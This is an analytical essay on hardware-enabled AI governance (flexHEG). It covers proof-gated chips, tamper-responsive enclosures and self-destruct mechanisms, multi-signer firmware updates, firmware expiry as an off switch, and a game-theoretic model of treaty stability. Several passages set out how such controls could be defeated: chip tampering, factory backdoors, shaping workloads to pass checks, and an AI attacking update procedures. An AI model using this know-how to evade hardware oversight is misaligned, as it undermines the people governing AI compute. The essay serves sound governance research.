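Even an honest and fully public design can contain bugs. For this problem, Dalrymple relies on HACMS, a DARPA project that developed high-assurance software for vehicles. Dalrymple argues that if attackers and defenders of software both do their best, "the defender just wins". The remaining work is development, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to the verified seL4 kernel and proving them correct.

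*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a project to secure a small commercial quadcopter. At the start, a team of professional attackers made it ignore its operator in flight, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Researchers then rewrote much of the software, partly in a new language that limits what programmers can express so that it is easier to prove things about the code. This produced about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code.

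They proved that the software never misuses memory, that it discards every message without valid credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually takes effect. The attackers returned with the complete source code, spent six weeks trying to break in, and failed. DARPA later tested the project's software on a Boeing helicopter.

These results support a narrower conclusion than Dalrymple's. The proofs cover particular properties, and one team's failure to break in over six weeks is only a test result, however good the team. Fisher and colleagues also gave the attackers no physical access to the quadcopter and assumed that its hardware was correct. These limits matter a great deal for AI chips, because a GPU's owner has physical access to it at all times. Dalrymple recognises this, and says that protection against physical and electromagnetic attacks is "less clearly possible"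 than secure software.

For the guarantee processor's own code, though, the comparison is apt, because it has to reject unauthorised messages much as the quadcopter's controller does.

Verified code can still carry out a badly designed check. Petrie and Aarne list exploiting such a check as a separate form of attack, in which a developer shapes a forbidden workload so that the device classifies it as permitted. They cite Volkswagen as an example of large-scale corporate deception, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests. Proving that the testing equipment had no bugs would not have exposed the deception.

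Part I of the 2025 report, by Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues, is much more cautious than the talk. Dalrymple's original plan for devices that report to nobody works only if the checks, the update process and the physical protection are all "essentially flawless". Petrie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could justify such trust in a technology before it has been widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would have to know who owns each device and where it is. The original design was supposed to make that information unnecessary.

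## Protecting the check from physical tampering

Even a correct proof gives no protection if the owner can alter the device that checks it. The checker sends the processor a single signal, "valid" or "invalid". If someone changes the hardware so that this signal always reads "valid", the chip will run any program, with or without a valid proof. Similarly, a flexHEG's receipts can be trusted only if its signing key is secure. IFP warns that there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring that is not grounded in the hardware.

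The harm from defeating one device's protection depends on how many devices the attacker needs. Petrie and Aarne note that stealing data may take only one compromised device, while evading a licence requirement may take thousands or millions. If defeating the protection on one chip cost $10,000 and took a specialist laboratory a week, a spy would gladly pay that to get a model's weights. A developer who wanted 10,000 unrestricted chips would need $100 million and about 190 years of laboratory time. An enclosure that cannot stop a determined state from stealing data might therefore still be enough to enforce a cap on large training runs.

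### How much protection each proposal demands

The standard of protection fell as the proposals became more detailed.

| Proposal | Standard | Response to intrusion | Human inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) | Proof that sensors detect every physically possible attack | Erase keys, and destroy hardware or dangerous materials where necessary | Hardware designed so that inspection reveals flaws |
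| The memo (2024) | No workable way around the check, even by sophisticated tampering | Disable the chip permanently | Unnecessary |
| Petrie and Aarne (2025) | Cheating costs most actors more than it gains them | Reveal the tampering or, where the device enforces rules, disable the chip | Random |
| Petrie and colleagues (2025), for early versions | Locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors | Wipe the memory and, optionally, the data the chip needs to start | Occasional, with a registry of owners and locations |

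Tegmark and Omohundro propose that engineers write precise models of the hardware, what an adversary can do, and which outcomes are unacceptable, then prove that no attack within those models succeeds. A device might carry sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A formal contract would state when the device must warn other devices and when it must delete data. The sensors also need guarantees, because a hacker might alter the picture from a single camera. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors and call for a formal way to calculate how much to trust the combined result.

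A proof of this kind covers only the attacks included in its model. In the flexHEG talk, Dalrymple gave a reason to think the list of attacks could be complete. Anything that enters or leaves a closed volume has to cross its surface, and signals weaken with distance. It should therefore be possible to list every route by which information could escape and mask each one with noise. The physics is reasonable, but the designer also has to make an assumption about how sensitive an attacker's instruments are. That assumption has to hold for as long as the chip is in use, and no proof about the enclosure can establish it.

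The memo drops the requirement for proof but keeps an absolute standard. In his talk, Dalrymple is a little less strict. He accepts that anyone can crush a machine or slice it open, but says it then "should fail bricked", meaning permanently useless.

Petrie and Aarne do not require perfect security. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that made secret violations harder through surprise inspections. It is a poor example, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Still, imperfect security can deter tampering by making it more trouble than it is worth, as most locks do with burglary.

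The proposals also match the enclosure to the device's purpose. If a device only verifies claims about past work, a *tamper-evident* enclosure is enough, because inspectors can see that someone has opened it and stop trusting its receipts. If the device has to enforce a rule in the future, the owner may not care about getting caught. For example, a government that has abandoned a treaty might break the seals openly. Enforcement therefore needs a *tamper-responsive* enclosure, which disables the chip before the intruder can use it.

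### Erasing keys and disabling chips

The basic response to an intrusion is *zeroisation*, the erasure of a device's cryptographic keys. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so a circuit can erase it almost instantly. Any model weights encrypted with that key become unreadable, and the device can no longer sign receipts. Zeroisation makes the device fail safely when something is wrong, roughly as a proof checker does for a program.

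Losing the key does not stop a chip from multiplying matrices, however. An owner who wants the chip's computing power and has no interest in its secrets may be happy to sacrifice them. For this reason, flexHEG designs that enforce rules add permanent self-disabling. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it:

- Capacitors could release a surge of voltage that damages critical circuits. This would suit existing chips, because it needs no change to the chip itself.
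- Antifuses are microscopic switches that can change state only once. A chip that works only with the right pattern of antifuses would stop for good if the tamper response changed them. Designers would have to build them in from the start.
- A small amount of reactive material on the chip's surface could destroy it with heat. Petrie and Aarne consider this more experimental.

A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered the development and testing of a self-destruct response for GPUs using commercially available products. The abstract suggests installing it at the factory, with an active tamper sensor, so that it would also protect chips in transit to the customer.

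Sensors need power even when the chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. The memo proposes batteries, or a power supply during shipment like the one used for refrigerated goods. It also suggests a fail-safe in which losing power triggers the self-destruct mechanism. This would stop an attacker from waiting for the battery to run down before tampering, but the chip would also be destroyed if the battery ran down by accident.

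False alarms are expensive because they destroy working chips. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once in a thousand years on average, a data centre with 100,000 of them would still lose about 100 chips a year. An attacker could also trigger alarms deliberately. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that destructive elements might be used to deny service, though they expect them to make physical attacks less rewarding overall. That is true for a thief, who gains nothing from a dead chip, but not for a saboteur who wants to disable it.

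Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This would stop a rival state from destroying a data centre by hacking it, although someone inside the building might still trigger the response.

### Enclosures for hot, unreliable chips

Manufacturers have put cryptographic processors in protective enclosures for decades. A common design embeds a fine conducting mesh in the enclosure wall and continuously measures its electrical properties, which change if the mesh is broken. Another design monitors radio waves inside the enclosure, because an intruding object would alter how they behave. Petrie and Aarne recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently, to avoid a single point of failure.

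The protective mesh can also be the source of the key. A *physically unclonable function* derives a secret number from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. If those differences are in the mesh, damaging it destroys the key, without needing a battery or a sensor to detect the damage. But generating the key can take seconds, while active sensing responds in closer to milliseconds, so Petrie and Aarne would combine the two. Losing the key disables the chip only if the chip needs something encrypted with it, such as its firmware. If the manufacturer's copy of that firmware leaked, this protection would be much weaker on every device.

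Heat is a bigger problem for AI chips than for the small processors that existing enclosures protect. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. One option is to put a very thin barrier between the chip and its cooler. Another is to enclose the cooler too and let air through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

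Engineers must also decide how much to enclose, from a single chip to an entire data centre. A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it does not have to fit around one particular chip, but someone will want to open it for repairs sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) uses Meta's figures for training Llama 3 to estimate about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a chip sealed on its own would run for an average of nearly six years before failing, while a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a failure about every 29 days.

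Not every failure needs a repair, but a rack that nobody may open would have to contain spares. Petrie and Aarne think including spares would be easier in Nvidia's NVL72, where the chips communicate through central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between others. An attacker who breaches a large enclosure also gets many chips at once.

The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, has four levels of security. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale at the highest level, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how their defences work, because secrecy is part of the protection. The flexHEG plan, however, needs an open design that rival states can examine, and publishing the enclosure's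 design would also help attackers.

Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate. Their standard of "secure enough" depends on that cost. Without an estimate, nobody can say whether freeing 10,000 chips from the check would take a week or a century.

### New work on AI hardware

Since 2025, other groups have begun to work on these problems, mostly to stop people from stealing AI models. One company, TamperSec, develops enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h writes that its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, and so protects model weights and on-chip governance mechanisms. If so, it would be close to what flexHEG needs, but a job advertisement is weak evidence compared with an independent attempt to break in.

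*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires AI chips to protect valuable models even when an attacker controls the host computer, intercepts the connections or physically attacks the hardware. The chips may run only authorised, cryptographically signed code, and data must be encrypted everywhere outside the chip. Racks that process protected models need shielded enclosures, inside a building that is shielded against radio signals and has controlled double-door entrances.

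This resembles proof-gated compute, with a signature in place of the proof. But the standard protects a data centre's owner from intruders, while a flexHEG must also resist the owner. Guards and locked doors can't stop an owner who controls them, so the standard's requirement that chips survive a physical attack is the part most useful to flexHEG.

Chip makers' own security features are improving, but they protect data more than they protect the hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), trusted execution environments, the protected areas inside a processor, still need research before regulators could rely on them in AI chips, mainly because they do not cover work spread over many GPUs. Nvidia is addressing this. VentureBeat reports that the company's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, encrypts all the connections among a rack's 72 GPUs and 36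 CPUs.

Encrypted connections stop people from reading data on the wires but do not show whether someone has altered the chips at either end. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its protected areas could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Later that year, Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* covered further attacks on such features.

### Whether the machine matches the proof

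Dickson's fifth and last limitation is that a proof about a design does not show that a particular machine matches the design. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that all parties could audit proofs about AI systems as easily as mathematical ones. Dickson gives the example of a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof that it cannot make harmful DNA. Even if every step of the proof is correct, it does not show that the physical machine has the same circuits as the design, with no defects and no hidden backdoor.

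To check a machine for physical tampering, an inspector might have to take it apart down to its smallest components, which may be impossible in practice. The problem is worse for an online chatbot, because the user never sees the machine. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems need intensive, continuous inspection, with access to the hardware, the source code, the design documents and the tools that produced them. AI companies would probably refuse, and giving inspectors that much access would create security risks.

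A signed record of the software on a chip partly answers this objection because a distant user can check it, but the record is good evidence only if nobody has copied the chip's key or altered the chip. The secure enclosure is meant to prevent both. It also means that inspectors who trust the factory only have to confirm that the enclosure is still intact, rather than examine every transistor on every visit.

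According to the memo, neither human inspections nor central "chip registries" would be needed. But Petrie and colleagues accept occasional inspections of early devices, a position close to that of Dickson, who wants continuous ones.

How often chips need inspecting depends on the rule being enforced. If an owner has altered 1,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only ten, the chance is about 3%. Occasional inspections can therefore protect a limit on large training runs, which use many chips, provided that inspectors can recognise tampering and the owner cannot swap the chips before the inspectors arrive. Dickson's demand is more reasonable for a DNA synthesiser, because a single altered machine could make a pathogen.

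The registry of owners and locations also has to be complete, because any chip missing from it escapes inspection. If the registry leaked, competitors could learn roughly how much computing power a company has, and a hostile state could learn the addresses of its rival's data centres. The registry would not show what the chips compute, and a flexHEG could still keep a developer's code and data private. Repairs also need supervision, and Petrie and Aarne want rules for maintenance visits so that nobody can pass off tampering as a repair.

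If inspectors will be visiting a data center anyway, they could guard the building and rely less on each chip's enclosure. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes combining cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming, guards and unannounced hardware inspections. It assumes that the data center's owner has agreed to monitoring and will cheat only if the risk of detection is low. Such an owner loses if inspectors catch a single violation, which reverses the usual situation in computer security, where one successful attack is enough to defeat the defender.

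The plan allows for a leak of a few kilobits per second. At 8 kilobits per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 30 years, though a short message could get out almost immediately. The author expects defenders to have the advantage in a guarded facility, but this is an early, untested judgement based on a three-week research sprint.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* goes further by avoiding any processor that both sides must trust. Equipment at the edge of the data centre records a digital fingerprint of all the traffic, and optical splitters let each side check the equipment without interfering with it. This still works only if the monitored cable is the only way for data to leave the building. Ensuring that requires physical monitoring, which the paper leaves to others. Nobody has yet tested the design in hardware.

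### Trusting the factory

An intact enclosure shows only that nobody has changed a chip since it was sealed, so the chip could have been compromised before then. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a published attack in which a hidden component built into a chip eventually opened a backdoor. They propose "provably protected manufacturing", a record of where each chip has been since it was made, and designs that make hidden changes easier to find. But a protected factory's machines and the instruments that inspect them also had to be made somewhere, so at some point people have to trust equipment they have tested but proved nothing about.

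A footnote in the memo puts the assembly chain out of scope, including how to detect and inspect chip factories and track components between them. This is a large omission for a proposal that requires its check to have no workable way around it, because a saboteur in the factory would not need to open the enclosure.

Petrie and colleagues make the supply chain a condition of trust. Every relevant party would have to be satisfied with how others secure and monitor the production of guarantee processors and enclosures. For an international agreement, they suggest that:

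- experts from rival states review the design documents and source code, and question any choice that has no good explanation
- inspectors take sample components apart to check that they match the documents
- manufacturers make the key components in separate facilities under close oversight
- monitors watch all the relevant chip factories, and an international body registers every powerful AI chip

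Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can only do this to samples and infer that the chips a data centre uses resemble them. Even if a sample matched the design perfectly, the design itself could contain a weakness that one of the states had hidden.

Enclosing each chip early in production gives fewer people a chance to tamper with it first. Adding enclosures to finished hardware leaves more time for tampering, and Petrie and Aarne accept that such enclosures may need extra supply-chain security. Nobody can go back and monitor how chips already in data centres were made, so Petrie and colleagues would treat the first international system, built from those chips, as temporary until factories can produce a new design under joint supervision.

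## Deciding who sets and changes the rules

Anyone who can change a chip's rules can get around them without breaking into its enclosure. One official update could raise or remove the FLOP limit on every chip that installs it. But the rules can't stay fixed for the life of the hardware, because a limit stops being effective once developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation. Each proposal therefore needs a way to change the rules after the chips have gone on sale, and some protection against the wrong people using it.

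Omohundro said in an October 2023 podcast interview that any procedure for updating the rules gives an AI something to attack, and that if one person controls the rules for a DNA synthesiser, that person becomes a target. He would have groups vote on the rules instead, ideally with better voting methods than today's. The Future of Life Institute, whose president is Tegmark, published the interview as *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*.

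### Limits on what an update may contain

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro propose that society agree on safety standards, that hardware enforce them automatically, and that provable meta-contracts control how people update them. They say little about how this would work. In the interview, Omohundro sketched a hierarchy of contracts with something like the US Constitution and its Bill of Rights at the top. An updated contract would have to be consistent with the one above it.

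Suppose the top-level contract guarantees that anyone may run any program that needs fewer than 10²⁰ FLOP. If a government proposes to block all programs above 10²⁴ FLOP, it can easily prove that the new rule respects the guarantee, because every program below 10²⁰ is also below 10²⁴. If it instead proposes that every program needs a licence, no such proof exists, because the rule would block unlicensed programs below 10²⁰ FLOP. The hardware would reject that update no matter how many officials had voted for it.

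Omohundro spoke of proving that one set of rules is "consistent" with another, but that test is too weak. The licence rule is consistent with the guarantee because a government could license everybody. The proof has to show that the new rule can never block what the higher rule protects.

It is easy to write a formal rule about a number of FLOP, but much harder to write one for a right to free speech or a ban on slavery, because someone would first have to define those concepts formally. Omohundro accepted that many details were missing and described his ideas as initial thoughts.

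### Counting signatures

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposes that several parties jointly sign each new version of the compliance firmware, which devices would receive in periodic broadcasts. The rules would come from a "multilateral decision-making process", but the memo leaves open who takes part.

In their engineering report, Petrie and Aarne describe how the device checks new firmware. It holds a list of *n* authorised signers and needs valid signatures from at least *k* of them. The device computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware, ignores duplicate signatures and those from anyone not on the list, and checks the rest against the signers' public keys. Small changes, such as adjusting a number within a set range, could need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system.

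This procedure establishes who approved an update but doesn't limit what the update does, so an update can change the list of signers or the number of signatures required. If three of five states are enough to approve an update, any three could remove the other two from the list or reduce the requirement to one signature. A meta-contract could rule out such changes.

### Dalrymple's original vision

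Dalrymple's original flexHEG concept was a flawless device that reports to nobody. States would agree on its rules together, and those rules would limit how they could be changed, so that no update could, for example, make devices start reporting on their owners.

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, explain in an appendix to Part I why they came to think this infeasible, at least for early devices. A chip can't judge intent or vaguely defined safety properties, and nobody could yet justify trusting uninspected devices. Outsiders would therefore need some information about the chips and their use, which would reduce the promised privacy.

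Restricting future rules is harder still. To forbid updates that make a device "phone home", someone has to define phoning home in the formal language used to write the rules. Suppose a rule lets a chip work only if it can exchange signals with a trusted landmark to confirm that it is in a permitted country. The rule doesn't require the chip to identify itself, but the landmark's operator could answer only chips that do. Every owner would then have to reveal which chips they have and roughly where, or lose the use of them. A definition of phoning home would have to cover arrangements like this, which depend on how people behave outside the chip.

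The language would also have to be general enough for rules that nobody has thought of yet, and simple enough for people to work out what a ruleset can't do. If a ruleset is just a list of numbers, such as a FLOP limit and an expiry date, people can easily show that it contains no kill switch, but it can't add a new kind of safety test. If a ruleset can be any program, it can express almost anything, including a well-hidden kill switch.

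A bottom layer of firmware would then have to enforce these restrictions, and nobody could ever be allowed to update it, since an update could remove them. Its developers would have to get it right the first time. The layer could require each new ruleset to come with a proof that it complies, as in proof-carrying code. AI systems have become very good at writing such proofs and could also help verify the layer itself. But people would still have to define "kill switch" and "backdoor", and a mistake in the definitions would be permanent.

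The remaining reasons are political. States may see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. Even if the technology worked perfectly, the people with the power to set the rules might not want to be bound by them. Engineering can't solve that problem, because governments would have to impose the restrictions on themselves.

Petrie and colleagues keep the open design and updatable rules, and their devices can still perform their basic functions without contacting an authority. But enforcement is now optional, and owners can instead send verified claims to other people. A government might compel an owner to do this, but the device itself almost never would.

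They conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original plan is probably to use the devices only for verification, and perhaps for voluntary commitments, with no forced updates. This is a big change, because Dalrymple wanted to protect owners from the authorities by making the device enforce the rules so reliably that nobody would need to ask them questions. In the revised plan, owners answer some questions but keep control of their chips.

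### Verification, commitments and enforced rules

The 2025 report describes three main settings.

| | Verification only | Binding commitment | Enforced ruleset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the rule | States agree on norms, and each owner decides whether to prove compliance | The owner, for a fixed period | The states whose signatures the device requires |
| What happens if the owner tries to break it | The program runs, but the owner can't prove compliance | The chip blocks the program until the commitment ends | The chip blocks the program until the states change the rule |
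| How a state can leave | Stop complying at any time | Let the commitment run out | Build chips without the device, or defeat the enforcement |

Verification relies on the threat of retaliation. If one state stops proving that it complies, the others can stop complying too, which leaves everyone in more danger.

With a binding commitment, an owner locks a rule into a set of chips for a fixed period, such as a year, and can't revoke it during that time. The chips can prove this to others. Two rival states could make matching commitments without an international rule-making body. Each would want the other to go first, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns, committing part of their hardware each time. If both states have 100,000 chips and commit 10,000 at a time, the difference between their committed totals never exceeds 10,000. The states could also promise to renew well before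 the old commitment expires, so that a missed renewal serves as a warning.

The choice of signers matters most for an enforced ruleset, which binds states for longer. In the simplest version that Aarne and Petrie describe in Part III, a few major states or blocs must all sign each change. Every signer can therefore block rules aimed at it, but new restrictions also need the consent of the state least worried about AI. Adding signers makes that consent harder to get, so smaller states could share one signature as a bloc.

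The alternative is a vote, but a majority could then slow down a type of chip that only one country uses, perhaps to make that country share its technology. Major states would therefore want enough votes to block a change. Aarne and Petrie put that number at *n* − *k*, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number needed to pass a change, but the correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. If a change needs 7 of 10 votes, a state needs 4 votes to block it, because if it had only 3, the other 7 could still pass the change. Some states might still accept a system without vetoes if they can't predict who will be in the minority, because a majority could then restrain any state that became too powerful.

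### When the firmware expires

Signatures keep unapproved rules off a device, but an owner who dislikes a new rule could still keep the old firmware. Aarne and Petrie therefore give each version a limited lifetime, for example three months, which the device measures with its own clock. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the device locks down. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly.

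Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which the chip needs a regularly renewed licence that states the oldest firmware version still allowed. A licence that expires is a more reliable off switch than a command to stop, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed similar hardware that would need a steady supply of short-lived crypto-tokens. Whoever issued the tokens could shut down every AI system that depended on them.

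Enforcing new rules through expiry can be slow in an emergency. If the states sign an urgent rule the day after an owner renews for three months, the owner can ignore it for most of that time. Shorter periods reduce the delay but make owners more dependent on the signers.

They also make disagreement more dangerous. If the states can't agree on the next version in time, every chip stops. One state could threaten to block agreement to win concessions. Worse, a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

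Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller group of signers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version. But if one signature is enough for an extension, a state could publicly approve a stricter version, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but it also makes it easier for a few states to block an extension. With three signers and a majority rule, any two could refuse an extension unless the third met their demands.

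Each state could also keep its signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs, so that a secret second signature would leave a gap in the sequence. Chips could prove which version they run, although a state might claim that some chips had been lost in transit.

A chip with expired firmware could fall back on a *baseline ruleset* instead of stopping completely. Petrie and colleagues compare this ruleset to a bill of rights because it always allows certain computations. It could allow any work on a cluster that is too small to be very dangerous and whose outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger cluster. It could also allow any workload that the authorities have signed as safe, such as answering users' questions with a particular model. Most chips that only run existing models might then never need a licence.

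The baseline has the same weakness as the permanent firmware in Dalrymple's vision. If someone finds a security hole in it, the signers can't repair it without the owners' cooperation. People may also discover what a model can do only long after the authorities have irrevocably approved it. It is also hard to choose how strict the baseline should be, because a generous one would let owners escape much of the control, while a very strict one would leave the chip little more useful than one that doesn't work.

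### Whether states would stick to an agreement

Critics of international AI agreements argue that any state could gain by breaking one and racing ahead. In an appendix to Part III, Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to work out when this would be true. Two states have an agreement, and each can keep it or defect. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race for dominance is worth *V*, and losing it is worth 0. An uncontrolled race has a probability *c* of ending in a catastrophe for both sides, which is also worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, the state that defects first wins with probability *w*.

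The expected value of defecting is therefore V × (1 − c) × w, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the status quo and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. The main text of Part III gives the first assumption as *at least* 1.5 times, but the appendix correctly treats 1.5 as an upper limit, since a bigger prize makes defection more tempting. With both values at their limits, the agreement is stable if w is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%, which the main text rounds to 75%. A state would then gain by defecting only if it were almost three times as likely to win as to lose.

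The result depends heavily on the value of winning. The formula gives these limits on *w*:

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 4 | 26% | 28% | 36% |

If the limit is below 50%, a state would defect even with no head start. This is a problem for the model's optimistic conclusion, because Aarne and Petrie say *V* would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They choose 1.5 as a compromise between that view and the view that states mostly want to keep what they have.

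Their 10% figure for catastrophe starts from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median answer among 2,778 machine-learning researchers was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The figure is higher than the survey's because the survey question allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate, and because a race could also cause smaller disasters, such as a war between great powers. But governments will act on their own estimates of the risk.

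Aarne and Petrie also say that if *c* is above 1/V, the agreement is stable however likely the defector is to win. This doesn't follow from their formula, which gives a threshold of 1 − 1/V. The two thresholds are equal when V is 2, but when V is 4, theirs is a 25% risk of catastrophe and the correct one is 75%.

They acknowledge that treating losing the race as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, since most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% limit falls to 61%.

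It is also harder to get a state to join an agreement than to stay in one. Under the main assumptions, a state with an 80% chance of winning the race would refuse an equal agreement, because the expected value of racing is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for the agreement. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions.

The model is more useful for comparing verification with enforcement. Under verification, a state that catches its rival cheating can immediately lift the restrictions on its own chips, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50%. Under an enforced ruleset, the honest state's chips stay restricted even after the cheater has evaded the rules. If the cheater has found a software flaw that unlocks all its chips at once, and can also veto the update that would unlock the honest state's chips, its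 advantage could be huge. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification is probably more stable, even though it seems weaker.

Verification has a serious drawback of its own. Both sides have huge numbers of unrestricted chips, so they can start a dangerous race the same day the agreement collapses. Enforcement would also be better if a few hours of rule-breaking could win the race outright, because retaliation would come too late. Aarne and Petrie did not find such a quick win plausible in 2025.

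### The danger of abuse

The interviewer on the Future of Life Institute podcast asked Omohundro how to stop a totalitarian state from using such hardware to forbid almost everything. He pointed to the hierarchy of contracts, but admitted that the technology was morally neutral and that a "draconian force" in charge of its design could create a terrible dystopia. The hierarchy would not protect against this, because a dictator would write the top-level contract and the proofs would enforce it.

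Tegmark and Omohundro had warned in their paper of a related danger, that no amount of technical safety work would be enough if the first company to build superintelligence could capture its own government.

The main safeguard in Aarne and Petrie's 2025 proposal is that several major states must approve every rule. This protects states from one another fairly well, but it protects citizens much less. Governments that disagree about almost everything else might all support a rule that stops chips from running chatbots that discuss certain political subjects. Aarne and Petrie want states to write into their laws or constitutions that the system may address only genuine threats to international security. They would also enforce the rules only on specialised AI chips, never on personal devices. These limits are sensible, but the legal ones work only in countries where courts can overrule the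 government.

Licences involve a similar trade-off. If any one of five states can license a company's chips, the company loses them only if all five refuse. This makes it hard to silence a dissident, but it also makes it hard to take chips away from a terrorist group, because the most lenient state sets the standard.

Aarne and Petrie reply that, with verification, the owner always knows what the device is reporting and can refuse to report. They add that governments would gain no new means of coercion, and that those that want to spy on their citizens can already do so. This is mostly fair, but Petrie and colleagues accept that a government could make verification compulsory. A legal duty to report is also easier to impose once every chip can produce the evidence.

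Their last argument is that no one will build such a system unless major governments come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons. Those governments would then impose some kind of control anyway, and flexHEGs could make it more private and less dependent on a single country. This is a good reason to prefer flexHEGs to cruder controls during an emergency, but a weaker defence of devices that enforce rules, because the hardware would stay in the data centres after the emergency and those who sign its updates would keep their power.

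Devices that only verify carry less of this risk, as long as owners can decline updates. But if all of a chip's data must pass through a guarantee processor, different firmware could make the processor block that data, and a government could pass a law requiring owners to install that firmware.

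## Building the hardware and getting it adopted

A ruleset can constrain only the chips that carry it, so somebody has to design and make such chips and persuade companies or governments to buy them. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on a worldwide mandate. But legislatures are unlikely to require a device that nobody has built, and the later proposals pay more attention to getting the first chips made.

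The 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, proposes building prototypes first, which would lower the barriers for the firms that would have to produce the hardware and the governments that might require it. The 2025 report also considers which customers would want parts of the device for their own purposes.

### From data-centre security to a treaty

Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that begins with companies protecting their own secrets:

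1. Companies buy chips with confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip works on it and signs a record of the software loaded. A custom network card acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers.
2. Governments require this equipment in some data centres, such as foreign ones that run export-controlled models, and install it in their own.
3. After an alarming incident, major governments agree to check one another's training runs. They start with the equipment already installed at the leading AI companies, then extend it to other data centres so that nobody can move a secret project there.
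4. Experts from rival states examine the design, and an international body oversees a replacement that all of them have approved.

This order lets engineers find the early faults while little depends on the device. A bug that wastes a day of a company's work in the first stage might let a state cheat undetected under a treaty.

The requirement for foreign data centres relied on the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The framework sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips and models. Most of the world was in tier 2, between close allies and countries under arms embargoes. From 2026, approved operators that ran export-controlled models in tier 2 countries would have had to keep the weights behind a narrow software interface, so that even a rogue employee with physical access could not steal them. Petrie and colleagues expected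 such rules to create demand for tamper protection and verification.

The framework did not last long enough to do so, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it. The 2025 report went online the following month and still proposed the same path.

Petrie and colleagues had also suggested that governments could create demand by requiring tamper protection on chips sold for high-security government work, or by making it a condition of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies. They noted that officials would struggle to write such a requirement because no standard existed for tamper protection on AI chips. The SL5 security standard of 2026 begins to fill that gap, although it is meant to protect a data centre's owner from intruders.

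Confidential computing has advanced without the framework, most visibly in Nvidia's rack-scale encryption. According to VentureBeat, AMD offers a rival approach based on open standards, and buyers should check the signed records themselves before relying on either.

This progress may not carry over to the later stages, because the buyer has less reason to want them. A company that rents out GPUs benefits from being able to prove to customers that it isn't reading their data, but it gains nothing from a casing that destroys the chip when the company itself opens it. Commercial demand is therefore likely to produce encrypted racks that sign records, but going further would take pressure from a government.

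Ammann and Dalrymple accept much of this in their essay for IFP, writing that market participants are unlikely to develop the technology on their own. They still see a commercial use for it, and compare today's AI market to the used-car trade before the odometer. Buyers could not tell how far a car had travelled, so they were wary of every car, and honest sellers gained once they could prove the mileage. The comparison is a good one, partly because sellers soon learned to wind odometers back, and any device that reports on its owner needs similar protection against tampering.

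Armed forces are another possible customer. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a planned prototype, led by Northrop Grumman, that pairs an Nvidia GPU with separate security hardware. The system would let the GPU process critical information only after determining that its environment is safe, but it would not check the program the GPU runs.

### Targets and money

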